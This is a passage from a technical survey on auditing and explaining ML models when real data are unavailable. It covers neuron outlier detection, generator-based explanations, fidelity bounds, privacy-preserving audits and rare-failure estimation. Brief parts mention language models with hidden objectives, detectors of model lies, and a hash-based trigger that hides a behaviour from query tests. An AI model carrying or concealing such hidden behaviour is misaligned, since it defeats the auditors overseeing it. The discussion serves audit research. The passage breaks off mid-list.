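where θ is the angle between *r*ᵢⱼ and *r*ⱼᵢ. Suppose one neuron detects huskies and another detects malamutes, a similar breed. Each scores 10 on its own pictures and 8 on the other's, so the lists are (10, 8) and (8, 10), and the distance is 0.11. If neither responded at all to the other's pictures, it would be 0.71.

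In a widely used network trained on ImageNet, neuron 154 was one of the outliers among 512 neurons, and its pictures contained shapes like Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues then added random Chinese characters to ordinary photographs. The neuron responded more strongly to a marked photograph than to an unmarked one in 94% of comparisons, and its neighbours on the map reacted similarly. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, but other researchers had already found that classifiers associate such marks with cartons.

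Synthetic pictures can show what a neuron responds to better than real pictures from a dataset other than the model's training data. For example, one neuron in CLIP, whose training data are secret, responds to *Star Wars*. Its synthetic pictures show this, but the ImageNet photographs that activate it most suggest something else, because ImageNet contains no *Star Wars* pictures.

A controlled test gives a fairer idea of how much is lost by working without data. Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then looked for the ten digit outputs as outliers. Averaged over five outlier-detection methods, the AUC was 0.89 with synthetic pictures and 0.90 with real ones. For the network with neuron 154, however, they used a version of the distance that compares responses across the whole layer. In the controlled test, that version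 scored only 0.76 with synthetic pictures and 0.87 with real ones.

An outlier neuron needs to be inspected before it can be called a fault. In CLIP, DORA flagged six of 2,048 neurons. One detected white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to detect rare but legitimate things. In another network, a detector of Latin text appeared only when the researchers widened the search from the top 1% of neurons to the top 3.5%. Bykov and colleagues also acknowledge that a fault spread over many neurons would no longer stand out. Most importantly for summarizing a model, DORA doesn't measure what share of inputs a group of neurons affects. It can show that a network reacts to watermarks, but someone still has to find out how many decisions depend on them.

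### Borrowing an image generator

More recent methods use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture that fits a text description. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for descriptions that make a diffusion model draw pictures that strongly activate a given classifier. Language models then help to turn these pictures into a written report on how the classifier recognises each class and where it is biased. The method needs neither training data nor correct labels. Carnemolla and colleagues report that it outperforms existing approaches on four image collections, including two of faces.

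The generator's biases can end up in the report. A diffusion model that usually draws huskies in snow will put snow in the pictures even if snow doesn't affect the classifier's output. An outsider can check for such an effect by requesting huskies on grass and seeing whether the output changes.

Other work describes pictures by concepts, such as whether a person wears glasses. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses a model trained on both pictures and text to compile a hierarchy of concepts, then uses those concepts to explain classifiers in areas from face recognition to retinal health. *DEPICT* (2024) swaps concepts between the captions of different pictures and generates new pictures to match, which shows how much each concept matters over a whole dataset. This method needs a diffusion model that can change one concept without changing the others, and according to the paper, a suitable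 one may not exist.

Feature statistics become useful again when they describe concepts. A hospital could report that 12% of its scans show a pacemaker and 30% come from a portable machine, and an outsider could use a generator to produce scans in those proportions. As before, though, the separate figures don't determine how many scans have both.

### Therapy: texts that a classifier helps to write

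For text, the borrowed generator is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Chaffin and Delaunay (2023), in *Honey, Tell Me What's Wrong*, combine one with the classifier they want to explain. Let *p*(*x*) be the language model's probability for a text *x*, and *D*(*c* | *x*) the classifier's probability that *x* belongs to class *c*. Their method, Therapy, looks for texts with a high value of

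*p*(*x*) × *D*(*c* | *x*),

which are both plausible and typical of the class. Chaffin and Delaunay name confidential data as one reason to need such a method, and query access to the classifier is enough for it.

Nobody could score every possible text, so Therapy uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique also used in programs that play Go. It tries a next word, lets the language model finish the text, gets the classifier's score for the result and credits the score to the word. It chooses which word to try next by the highest value of

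average score + *k* × *p* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *p* is the language model's probability for the word, *n* the number of times the search has tried it, *N* the number of tries for all the alternatives together and *k* a constant. Suppose the text begins "The camera is" and the class is "positive review". The search has tried "great" four times with an average score of 0.8, and "black" once with a score of 0.5. If their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1 and *k* = 1, "great" gets 0.89 and "black" gets 0.61, so the search tries "great" again. The second term shrinks as *n* grows, which gives neglected words a chance.

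After generating 3,000 texts per class, Therapy fits a logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per word, to predict the class of each text. The regression's inputs are word counts, scaled down for words found in many texts. The words with the largest weights are the explanation.

To test this, Chaffin and Delaunay needed a classifier whose important words they already knew, so they used logistic regression again. They trained one model to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative and another to sort news articles into four subjects. The table shows how well each explanation's ranking of words matched the true ranking, averaged over the classes. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

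| Method | Texts it used | Reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Real, from the right collection | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| LIME | Real, from the right collection | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Therapy | Generated with the classifier's help | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Plain generation | Generated freely, then labelled by the classifier | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| LIME | Real, from the other collection | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | Real, from the other collection | 0.14 | 0.07 |

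SHAP is clearly best with the right texts and worst with the wrong ones, partly because it can only find words that occur in the texts it receives. But camera reviews are an unusually bad choice for explaining a news classifier. Most outsiders could find public news articles, and the test does not show how well SHAP would do with those.

Plain generation is closest to the procedure for tables, in which the outsider invents inputs first and then queries the model. It did as well as Therapy on reviews and only somewhat worse on news, where the subjects overlap more. Guiding the generator therefore helped less than one might expect, and it takes far more queries because the search runs the classifier repeatedly as it generates text. The test was also easy, because a list of weighted words describes a logistic regression completely. Such a list could not describe a network that treats "not good"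 differently from "good".

Chaffin and Delaunay suggest, as future work, applying SHAP or LIME to the generated texts. This would make Therapy very similar to the procedure for tables. Because the texts are deliberately stereotyped, an outsider who applied these methods to them could learn which words matter, but not how often those words determine the result in a real case.

### Prompts written by another model

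A large language model answers prompts with text instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes, so a summary of the model has to describe kinds of behaviour. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one model, the "scientist", to write tests for another, the "subject". In each round, the scientist is given a random sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks as a short program, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It discards the proposal if it is too similar to existing tasks. Otherwise, the subject attempts it several times, and either the program or a language model judge scores the results.

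In the main experiment GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played both parts. After 5,000 rounds it had produced 1,330 tasks that were new enough, at about ten cents each. Lu and colleagues converted the task descriptions into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, placed them on a map with t-SNE and grouped them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and sets the number of clusters automatically. This gave 25 clusters, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not make the replacement.

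Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marking matched human judgement with an F1 score of 0.86, but it was slightly too generous and matched less well on the hardest tasks.

The clusters group the questions, whereas the methods for tables group explanations of the answers. A habit such as skipping one instruction out of three could therefore be scattered over several clusters if it appeared in programming, puzzles and creative writing. The scientist also adapts the difficulty to the subject, so the share of failed tasks is not a failure rate any user would experience.

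Lu and colleagues then kept GPT-4o as the subject and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet the scientist. Claude produced 2,873 new tasks, many of them more abstract or fanciful, such as inventing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. The tasks formed 46 clusters, nearly twice as many as with the previous scientist. Repeated runs with one scientist gave consistent collections of tasks, which the team takes as evidence of a stable "signature" of the subject. But part of that signature must come from the scientist, because changing only the scientist changed the clusters. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists together, which seems right.

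In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) tried to remove the prompt writer's influence by using 36 short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." They collected 16,000 continuations from each of 16 open models, 256,000 in all. The language model GPT-OSS-120B then assigned each text a category and a subcategory. The 123 categories with at least 50 texts covered 98.6% of the texts.

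The model families wrote about different subjects. Programming and mathematics made up 51.7% of the texts from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models. Meta's Llama wrote literature more often than any other family, at 9.1% of its texts. Religion accounted for 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Some texts ended in endless repetition, and Llama's repeated phrases included working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. The original labelling model came from one of the families under study, but the main results held when Kwon and Zou changed it, and also when they changed the method of comparing meanings and the selection of prompts.

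Kwon and Zou left the chat template, the standard markers that format text as a conversation with a user, out of these prompts. With the template, models often replied only with a short question about what the user wanted. The percentages therefore describe a situation that few users encounter. They also don't measure ability. GPT-OSS wrote about law in under 0.2% of its texts, but it does not necessarily do worse on legal tests.

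### No agreed set of prompts

The comparison with the loan model partly holds, because an outsider can still invent inputs, sort the results and report the size of each group.

The bank's summary, however, describes a definite set of applicants, and the flag rule covers 5% of them whether or not the outsider can find this out. A language model has no comparable set of prompts. Its training text is mostly not a record of requests to it, and a programmer, a student and a lawyer will send it quite different requests. A figure such as "27% programming" is therefore true only of the prompts it was calculated from.

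Missing inputs are also a worse problem here than in the loan example. Independent draws made the two loan flags coincide too rarely, but a large enough sample would still include such cases. If a prompt writer never produces some kind of request, generating more prompts won't help, and there is no list of all possible prompts to check against.

A company that runs a chatbot could help by publishing what share of its users' requests concern programming, health or law, and what share are in each language. An outsider could then generate prompts in those proportions, much as with the bank's page of statistics. But the outsider wouldn't know how many health questions are in Spanish unless the company also reported combinations of topic and language.

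## Checking a summary without real data

Without real records, an outsider can check how often a summary matches the model only by comparing the two on newly invented inputs, such as loan applications, pictures or prompts. The fidelity measured this way applies to real cases only if they resemble the invented ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which is about using open language models to explain closed ones, therefore ties every fidelity measure to a particular dataset and a particular claim.

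### How far fidelity can move

Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. If an input *x* has probability *P*(*x*) under one and *Q*(*x*) under the other, the distance is

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|,

summed over all possible inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no inputs in common.

Let *A* be the set of inputs on which the summary agrees with the model. Its fidelity is *P*(*A*) under one distribution and *Q*(*A*) under the other, so the difference is the sum of *P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*) over *A*. This sum is largest when *A* contains exactly the inputs that are more common under *P*. Both distributions add up to 1, so the surplus on those inputs equals the shortfall on all the others, and each is half of the total absolute difference. It follows that

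|*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

In the loan example, suppose that independent draws get everything right except how the two flags occur together.

| Flags on | Real applicants | Independent draws | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90.25% | 4.75 points |
| Exactly one | 0% | 9.5% | 9.5 points |
| Both | 5% | 0.25% | 4.75 points |

The differences add up to 19 points, so the distance is half that, 9.5 points, even though each flag is on in 5% of cases under both distributions. One summary doesn't use the flags and gives −z2 for owners and z1 for everyone else. A second summary is the same, except that it gives −3 whenever at least one flag is on.

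| Summary | Matches the score on independent draws | Matches the score on real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the flags | 99.75% | 95% |
| Gives −3 if either flag is on | 90.5% | 100% |

The second summary's fidelity changes by 9.5 points, the most the bound allows. An outsider who chose the summary with the higher synthetic fidelity would pick the worse of the two.

Feature statistics alone cannot put a useful limit on a summary's error, because the bound depends on a distance that the outsider cannot calculate from them. Suppose ten yes/no features are each on half the time. If they are independent, all 1,024 combinations are equally likely. If they always agree, only two combinations occur. The ten marginal distributions are the same in both cases, yet the distance between the two joint distributions is 99.8 points. If the real features always agree, a summary that fails only when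 all ten agree would have a fidelity of 99.8% on independent draws and 0% on the real data.

### Auditing with the wrong population

*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for discrimination audits. One of its measures is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive decision. The proof uses a model that ignores group membership except among people with a certain feature, where it approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. If no real customer has this feature, the true gap is 0, but an auditor who invents a population in which a share α of people have it will measure a gap of α. The distance between the real and invented populations is also α.

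A page of feature statistics would prevent this mistake, because it would show that the feature never occurs. It would not help with a model that treats owners and renters alike unless exactly one loan flag is on, in which case it approves every owner and no renter. The true gap is again 0, but drawing each feature independently would give a gap of 9.5 points.

The proof shows how large the bias can get, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tested a realistic case. They trained a model on California census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and its true gap between men and women was 0.01. An auditor who used people from another state would have misestimated that gap by about 0.13 on average. They treat 0.2 as the largest tolerable gap, based on the rule that one group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other's. That threshold is generous, because if the higher rate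 is 40%, any gap above 0.08 breaks the rule. Most of these auditors were far off, even though they used real people with realistic combinations of features, because those people came from a different state.

Their remedy, P2NIA, has the platform prepare the test data:

1. The auditor states how many records it wants and which group to protect.
2. The platform runs its model on its own records.
3. It chooses a way to protect them with differential privacy, either by adding noise or by training a generator.
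4. It produces the requested number of noisy or synthetic records, including the model's predictions.
5. It sends these to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the gap without querying the model.

The simplest version keeps each value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + *k* − 1), where *k* is the number of possible values, and otherwise replaces it with another value at random. The auditor knows this probability and can correct the totals. Two other versions, MST and AIM, add noise to counts for small combinations of columns and generate records that fit the noisy counts. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues made these generators preserve the relationships between group, true outcome and prediction, along with 12 randomly chosen pairs of columns. That is enough for a fairness measure, but the random choice could easily leave out a pair like the loan flags.

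On Adult and a larger census dataset, P2NIA came close to the true gap with a modest number of records when ε was 10, while the ordinary audit settled on a wrong value however many queries it made. But the ordinary auditor drew every feature uniformly, the same weak baseline as in the I-Nets tests, so the results do not show how much P2NIA improves on draws from real feature statistics. Setting ε to 10 also gives very little privacy, since the formula then changes a yes/no value only about once in 22,000 records. The estimates got worse with smaller values of ε, and on the larger dataset MST and AIM became unstable at intermediate values.

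### Checking the owner's claims

P2NIA also requires the auditor to believe the platform, which chooses the records and runs the model. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how an auditor can check claims by an owner who may be lying. Their method covers any claim about how often a yes/no statement is true, so it can cover "the summary agrees with the model". The simplest version goes as follows:

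1. The auditor selects a large set of inputs.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports whether the statement is true for each.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the average of these answers is too far from the figure claimed.
4. The auditor re-runs a small random selection and rejects the claim if any answer was false.

The amount of work depends on a tolerance *g*. If the method should accept claims that are off by up to 1 percentage point and reject those off by more than 6, then *g* is 0.05, and there is no guarantee for claims in between. With a 5% chance of an unrepresentative sample, the paper's formula requires the owner to provide answers for 8 ln(2/0.05)/0.05², or 11,805, inputs. If the claim is false but the average still passes, more than *g*/4 of those answers must be false, which is 1.25% here. An auditor who checks 239 answers at random would find at least one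 false answer with 95% probability, while doing about 2% of the owner's work. The owner's work grows with 1/*g*² and the auditor's only with 1/*g*. The paper's main protocol needs a similar number of model runs but less communication.

The inputs can come from the real population or from a public generator. With the real population, the auditor has to collect the whole sample, and Couteau and colleagues prove that the owner can't help the auditor avoid this unless the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. An outsider without real records has to use a public generator. The auditor then needs to generate only the inputs it re-runs. Both sides can derive the whole set from a public random number, such as a lottery result, so neither can choose convenient inputs. The owner can answer once for many auditors.

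The auditor does not have to trust the owner's answers, but the guarantee holds only if both sides fix the generator and the statement beforehand, the owner does not change the model after learning the inputs, and the owner answers before finding out which inputs the auditor will re-run. If people judge the outputs, for example as harmful or harmless, the two sides may disagree. The paper's protocol for this case works as long as their average disagreement is less than half of *g*.

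The guarantee covers only the generator's inputs. Couteau and colleagues note that if the real population is within a distance τ of the generated one, the real rate can differ by at most a further τ, but their method does not supply τ. For a claim about a group that makes up a share β of the generated inputs, the possible error rises to 2τ/(β − τ). With the loan model's distance of 9.5 points, this loose limit is 62 points for homeowners. The formula gives no limit for applicants with both flags on, because their share of the generated inputs is smaller than τ. The outsider could use the method to confirm the 99.75% fidelity with very little effort, but would still not know about the 95%.

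### A number from the data holder

The most direct check is for the bank to run the finished summary on real records and tell the outsider its fidelity. With 1,000 records, the bank would report about 95%, give or take 1.4 points. The outsider would know that the summary is wrong about roughly one real applicant in twenty, but not which ones. Separate figures for owners and renters would not help, since both would be about 95%. A figure for each flag would be much more useful, because the summary that ignores the flags is wrong about every paper application.

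The outsider should finish the summary before asking the bank for its number. If the outsider keeps revising the summary to improve that number, the number is no longer an independent test, and each new answer also reduces privacy. The outsider also has to trust the bank to calculate the number correctly.

The bank could also test the synthetic inputs by training a classifier to tell them from real records. On an equal mixture, the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½ TV. For the loan data, the best rule is to call an applicant synthetic if exactly one flag is on. This rule is right 54.75% of the time, so an accuracy close to guessing can still mean a TV distance of 9.5 points.

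*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on Adult. The classifier recognised independent draws with 80.8% accuracy, which implies a distance of at least 62 points. Part of that distance came from mismatches in single features, which were off by 6.5 points on average. When the synthetic records were built from two real tables that shared one column, accuracy fell to 58.8%, which implies a distance of at least 18 points. This test can only show that a sampler is bad, because a better classifier might give a larger distance.

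Estimates from real records can also be unreliable when a group is small. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested disease classifiers on scans. The small real test set had fewer than 200 images for some groups, such as female patients under 20. For that group, the real images gave an estimate of the classifier's F1 score that was off by 0.114, while a large synthetic set gave one that was off by 0.002. The real images gave better estimates for groups with enough of them. A hospital's overall fidelity figure may therefore be accurate even if its figure for young female patients is wrong.

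Even high fidelity on real records shows only that the summary agrees with the model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that some surrogates that closely matched a neural network predicted real outcomes worse than a simple linear formula trained on the data. A bank that wants to know why customers repay their loans would need a different test.

### Planting known strategies

An outsider can test the procedure by hiding a rule in a model and checking whether the summary reports it. Query access is enough, because the outsider can write a small program that passes most inputs to the bank's model but changes the answer when a chosen condition holds. A colleague who does not know the condition then runs the whole procedure on the program.

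This shows roughly how common a strategy must be for the procedure to find it. Suppose each flag is set in 5% of inputs. Among 10,000 independent draws, a planted rule that needs one flag applies to about 500 inputs, a rule that needs two applies to about 25, and a rule that needs three applies to about one. If the procedure finds the first two rules but not the third, the outsider should not claim that the model has no three-flag rules.

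Success is harder to interpret. If the procedure finds 20 out of 20 planted rules, it could still miss up to 14% of rules of the same kind, at 95% confidence, and the test doesn't measure how often it misses other kinds. Performance on other kinds can be much worse. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors to recognise lies by language models. With full access to the models' internal layers and the most training data, the detectors had an average AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. A clustering procedure doesn't learn from labelled examples, so its results might not fall as sharply. The paper also describes an earlier auditing game in which a team with a language model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not.

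Planted strategies can also make an audit look easier than it is. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers with known demographic parity gaps and trained a network to estimate the gaps. Except with the smallest networks, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifiers' internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is encouraging for auditors who can't see a model's weights. However, the queries came from the same distribution that defined the true gap, so the experiment did not test for the problem that misled the auditors of the California model.

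### Varying the joint distribution

The outsider can also repeat the analysis under different joint distributions that all fit the feature statistics. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, developed the theory for lenders that do not record their customers' race. Such a lender can combine its decisions with census data on surnames and neighbourhoods, but the two datasets usually do not determine the racial gap in approvals. Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest range that contains every gap consistent with both datasets. A narrow range that excludes zero establishes a disparity without further assumptions, while a wide range is a reason not to draw any conclusion.

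The same reasoning gave the earlier range of 0% to 5% for the loan model's flag rule. In general, two features with frequencies *p* and *q* occur together in at least max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and at most min(*p*, *q*) of all cases. If the outsider knows that a summary fails only when both flags are on, the summary's real fidelity must be at least 95%, whatever the joint distribution. If each flag were on in 60% of cases, the guarantee would fall to 40%. The guarantee covers only failures the outsider has already located.

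In a companion paper, also called *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by listing possible joint distributions of three yes/no features. They simulated 25,000 audits, averaging almost 6,000 joint distributions each, and the range of results always contained the true fairness figure. The average of the range was much less reliable. For the demographic parity gap, its errors nearly cancelled out across all the audits but had a spread of about 15 points, so an outsider should report the range. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of features.

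With more features, the outsider has to choose a few plausible cases. For the loan model, the flags might be independent, always coincide or never coincide, and owners might earn the same as renters or more. A finding that appears in every run could still depend on an assumption that all the runs share. For example, if they all use Gaussian copulas, none will include three features that are independent in pairs but dependent as a group.

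When a finding changes between runs, the outsider can tell from it which extra statistic to request. For the flag rule, that would be the share of applicants with both flags on.

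## Why rare failure modes are missed, and what helps

A summary can omit a rare failure mode for three reasons. The outsider's queries may never trigger the behaviour, the clustering algorithm may merge the few cases that do appear into a larger group, or the cases may be easy to see but nobody has the correct answers needed to tell that the model is wrong. Sending more queries helps if nothing has triggered the behaviour yet, but it does little to separate merged cases and nothing to supply the correct answers.

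### How many queries it takes

Suppose a behaviour occurs on a share *p* of inputs. Then *n* independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

queries. For the bank's flag rule, 59 real records would be enough. Independent draws make the two flags coincide twenty times too rarely, which raises the number to 1,197. Most outsiders can still afford that. But a failure that needs ten particular flags, each on in 5% of inputs, would take about 3 × 10¹³ independent draws, or almost a thousand years at a thousand queries a second. If those ten flags always came on together in the bank's data, 59 real records would still do.

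By the same formula, if 10,000 queries produce no failure, the outsider can be 95% confident that the failure affects less than 0.03% of inputs drawn in the same way, which still allows up to about 300 failures per million inputs.

One sighting is also rarely enough to describe a pattern. The analyst needs about 11,000 independent draws for a 95% chance of getting at least 20 flagged applicants. If the bank adds privacy noise to its figures, a pattern that affects only a handful of people may disappear before sampling begins.

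### How clustering loses a small group

When we grouped the loan applicants by their largest attribution, the flags got their own group, however few applicants were in it. K-means doesn't guarantee this, because it places its centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its centre.

Take two groups that contain shares *a* and *b* of the inputs, with centres a distance *d* apart. If k-means merges them, the shared centre lies between the two, and the average squared distance rises by

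*ab*/(*a* + *b*) × *d*².

With 60% of inputs in the large group, 0.25% in the small one and a distance of 3 between them, merging the two adds about 0.022 to the clustering error. Suppose the large group follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 in some direction. Cutting it in half along that direction reduces the error by 0.6 × 2/π, or about 0.38. This is seventeen times as much, so an extra cluster would be used to split the large group. The small group would get its own cluster only if it were more than 12 units away or contained at least about 4.6% of the inputs.

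The flag rule covers 5% of real applicants, and renters without flags make up 57%. With those shares, separating the flags saves 0.41 and splitting the renters in half saves 0.36. The same algorithm could therefore find the flag rule in real records and miss it in independent draws, even if the draws contained hundreds of flagged applicants.

Asking for more clusters helps only slowly. Splitting the large group into three, four and then five pieces reduces the k-means error by roughly a further 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02, so the flags would get their own cluster only after k-means had split the renters about five ways. An analyst who stopped at the usual handful of clusters would not see that separate cluster.

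Density-based clustering, such as the HDBSCAN algorithm Lu and colleagues used, is a better choice because it can detect even a small group if the group is tight enough. If the outsider describes each applicant by gradients, all 25 flagged applicants among 10,000 draws have gradients of exactly zero and form a perfectly tight group. But the algorithm treats any group smaller than a minimum size set by the analyst as noise. With 1,000 draws, the two or three flagged applicants would probably fall below that minimum.

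Methods that search for patterns have a similar setting. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing software built on language models, describes SliceTeller, a tool that looks for combinations of values above a minimum frequency. A lower minimum lets the tool find rarer combinations, but it can also produce a very large number of them, and the tool then has to remove the redundant ones.

The outsider can also list every input that fits no cluster well. This takes no extra queries and is worth doing every time, although most of the unusual inputs are harmless. Among 10,000 draws, about 27 applicants have an income more than three standard deviations from the average, and about the same number have both flags on. A few follow-up queries can tell these groups apart. Turning off one flag moves a flagged applicant's score from −3 to an ordinary value, while a small change in a very high income moves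 the score only slightly.

### Outputs without correct answers

Even if the flagged applicants get their own cluster, the outsider learns only that the model rejects them. Rejecting them is a mistake if they would have repaid, but neither the feature statistics nor the scores show whether they would have.

Researchers who do have correct answers can look for mistakes directly. An error slice is a group of inputs on which a model systematically errs, and slice discovery is the search for such groups. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives melanomas on darker skin as an example. It identifies two difficulties, finding errors that share a cause and explaining that cause in terms people understand. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers models that locate objects in images, starts with a hypothesis about the cause, perhaps that the object is partly hidden. It then checks whether errors are more common in images that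 fit the hypothesis better.

Some of the methods that *CASPER* describes include the errors in the clustering. A small group with an unusually high error rate can then stand out even if its inputs look ordinary. K-means on attributions can't make such a group stand out.

All of this requires correct labels. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the work of marking which errors belong together, but still assumes a correct label for every example. An invented applicant has no repayment history, so slice discovery doesn't work on synthetic inputs. It may not work for the bank either, because the bank refuses everyone with both flags on and never finds out which of them would have repaid.

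An outsider can recognise some failures from the outputs alone. A score that falls when income rises is suspicious whatever the applicant would have done, and so is a large effect from a feature that should matter little. For example, an unverified address lowers the score from 1 to −3 for a renter with z1 = 1 who applied on paper, but doesn't change it if the same renter applied online. The outsider can't prove that this is an error but can ask the bank to justify it.

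For language models, a second model can supply the missing labels. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest defining "writes buggy code" as code in which GPT-4 reports a bug. This is practical for common failures but much less reliable for rare ones. If one answer in 100,000 is a real failure and the judging model wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

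### Drawing rare cases on purpose

An outsider who suspects that combinations of flags matter doesn't have to wait for them to coincide. Importance sampling means drawing inputs from a distribution *Q* in which the rare case is common, then correcting for the change. If *P* is the original distribution,

share of failures under *P* = average over draws from *Q* of (*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) × *F*(*x*),

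where *F*(*x*) is 1 if the model fails on *x* and 0 otherwise.

For the loan model, *Q* could set each flag by a coin toss. Both flags are then on in a quarter of the inputs, and each such input gets a weight of 0.0025/0.25 = 0.01. In 1,000 draws, about 250 applicants have both flags on. The estimate is then 250 × 0.01/1,000 = 0.25%, with a standard error of 0.014 percentage points. Ordinary independent draws would need about 133,000 queries for the same precision.

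The gain is far greater for the failure that needs ten flags. Setting each flag by coin toss turns all ten on in one input out of 1,024 on average, so it takes 3,067 queries instead of 3 × 10¹³ to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Uniform draws misrepresent the bank's customers badly, but they are good at finding rare combinations of yes/no features.

The correction restores only the distribution the outsider assumed. In the example, the estimate of 0.25% is very precise for independent draws but wrong by a factor of twenty for the bank. If the bank later reveals the true share, the outsider can reweight the same queries, as with the saved Shapley values.

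Coin tosses stop working if a failure needs 30 flags at once, or several numbers that each fall in a narrow range. The outsider then has to learn which kinds of input are likely to fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for language models with the cross-entropy method. The method tests a few inputs, shifts *Q* towards the kinds that failed, repeats, and finally reweights the results. The paper's example is school mathematics problems with interchangeable details, where a small set of inputs caused failures at disproportionately high rates. A program can calculate the right answers to such problems, so the outsider doesn't need labelled data.

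### Estimating the rarest outputs

Wu and Hilton tested how well such methods work for events too rare to observe directly. They drew each input token, a word or piece of a word, independently using a fixed list of frequencies, which is very similar to drawing independently from feature statistics. The event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction for what comes next.

They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight distributions. They then chose up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method a budget of roughly 65,000 inputs. The main methods work as follows:

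- **Token-by-token importance sampling** uses gradients to find input tokens that push the model towards the target, and draws those more often at each position.
- **Random-walk importance sampling** changes one token at a time, favouring inputs that bring the target closer, so it can also find combinations.
- **Recombined activations** avoids searching for inputs. It records the network's last activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each into one component that matters especially for the target and a remainder. Pairing every component with every remainder gives 4.3 billion artificial cases.

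The error measure is *r* − ln *r* − 1, where *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate. It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table shows the average over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
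| Token-by-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

An error of 1.5 means the estimate is about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. That is accurate enough to tell one in 100,000 from one in a billion, but not to make much finer distinctions.

The table also makes the methods look better than they are. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They did this partly because many estimates were zero, which their error measure can't handle. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using an error measure that accepts zeros. Both kinds of importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens. The recombined-activations method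 tended to overestimate, because it treats the component and the remainder as independent when they are not.

Parulekar and Liu propose a method that starts from typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes altered copies of them and repeats. It was usually more accurate than recombining activations when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombining activations did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone looking for rare failures would probably prefer that bias, since an estimate that is too low could lead them to stop searching too early.

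These methods all need the network's gradients or activations, so an outsider who can only send queries cannot use them. Searching for inputs also has a limit in principle, which Wu and Hilton illustrate with a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, even though the probability of that code is easy to estimate. A developer can use this kind of trigger to hide a behaviour from query tests.

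### Estimates from queries alone

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a method called RareTrap that needs only query access. One of its tests estimates how often a model produces an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes a lot of computing power:

1. It draws 200 numbers from a bell curve and converts them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the numerical codes that a small open language model assigns to tokens.
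2. It sends 1,000 such prompts and records the length of each answer.
3. It keeps the 100 prompts with the longest answers and slightly alters the numbers behind them. It accepts an altered prompt only if the answer is at least as long as the shortest of those 100.
4. It repeats this with the new set until enough answers reach the target.

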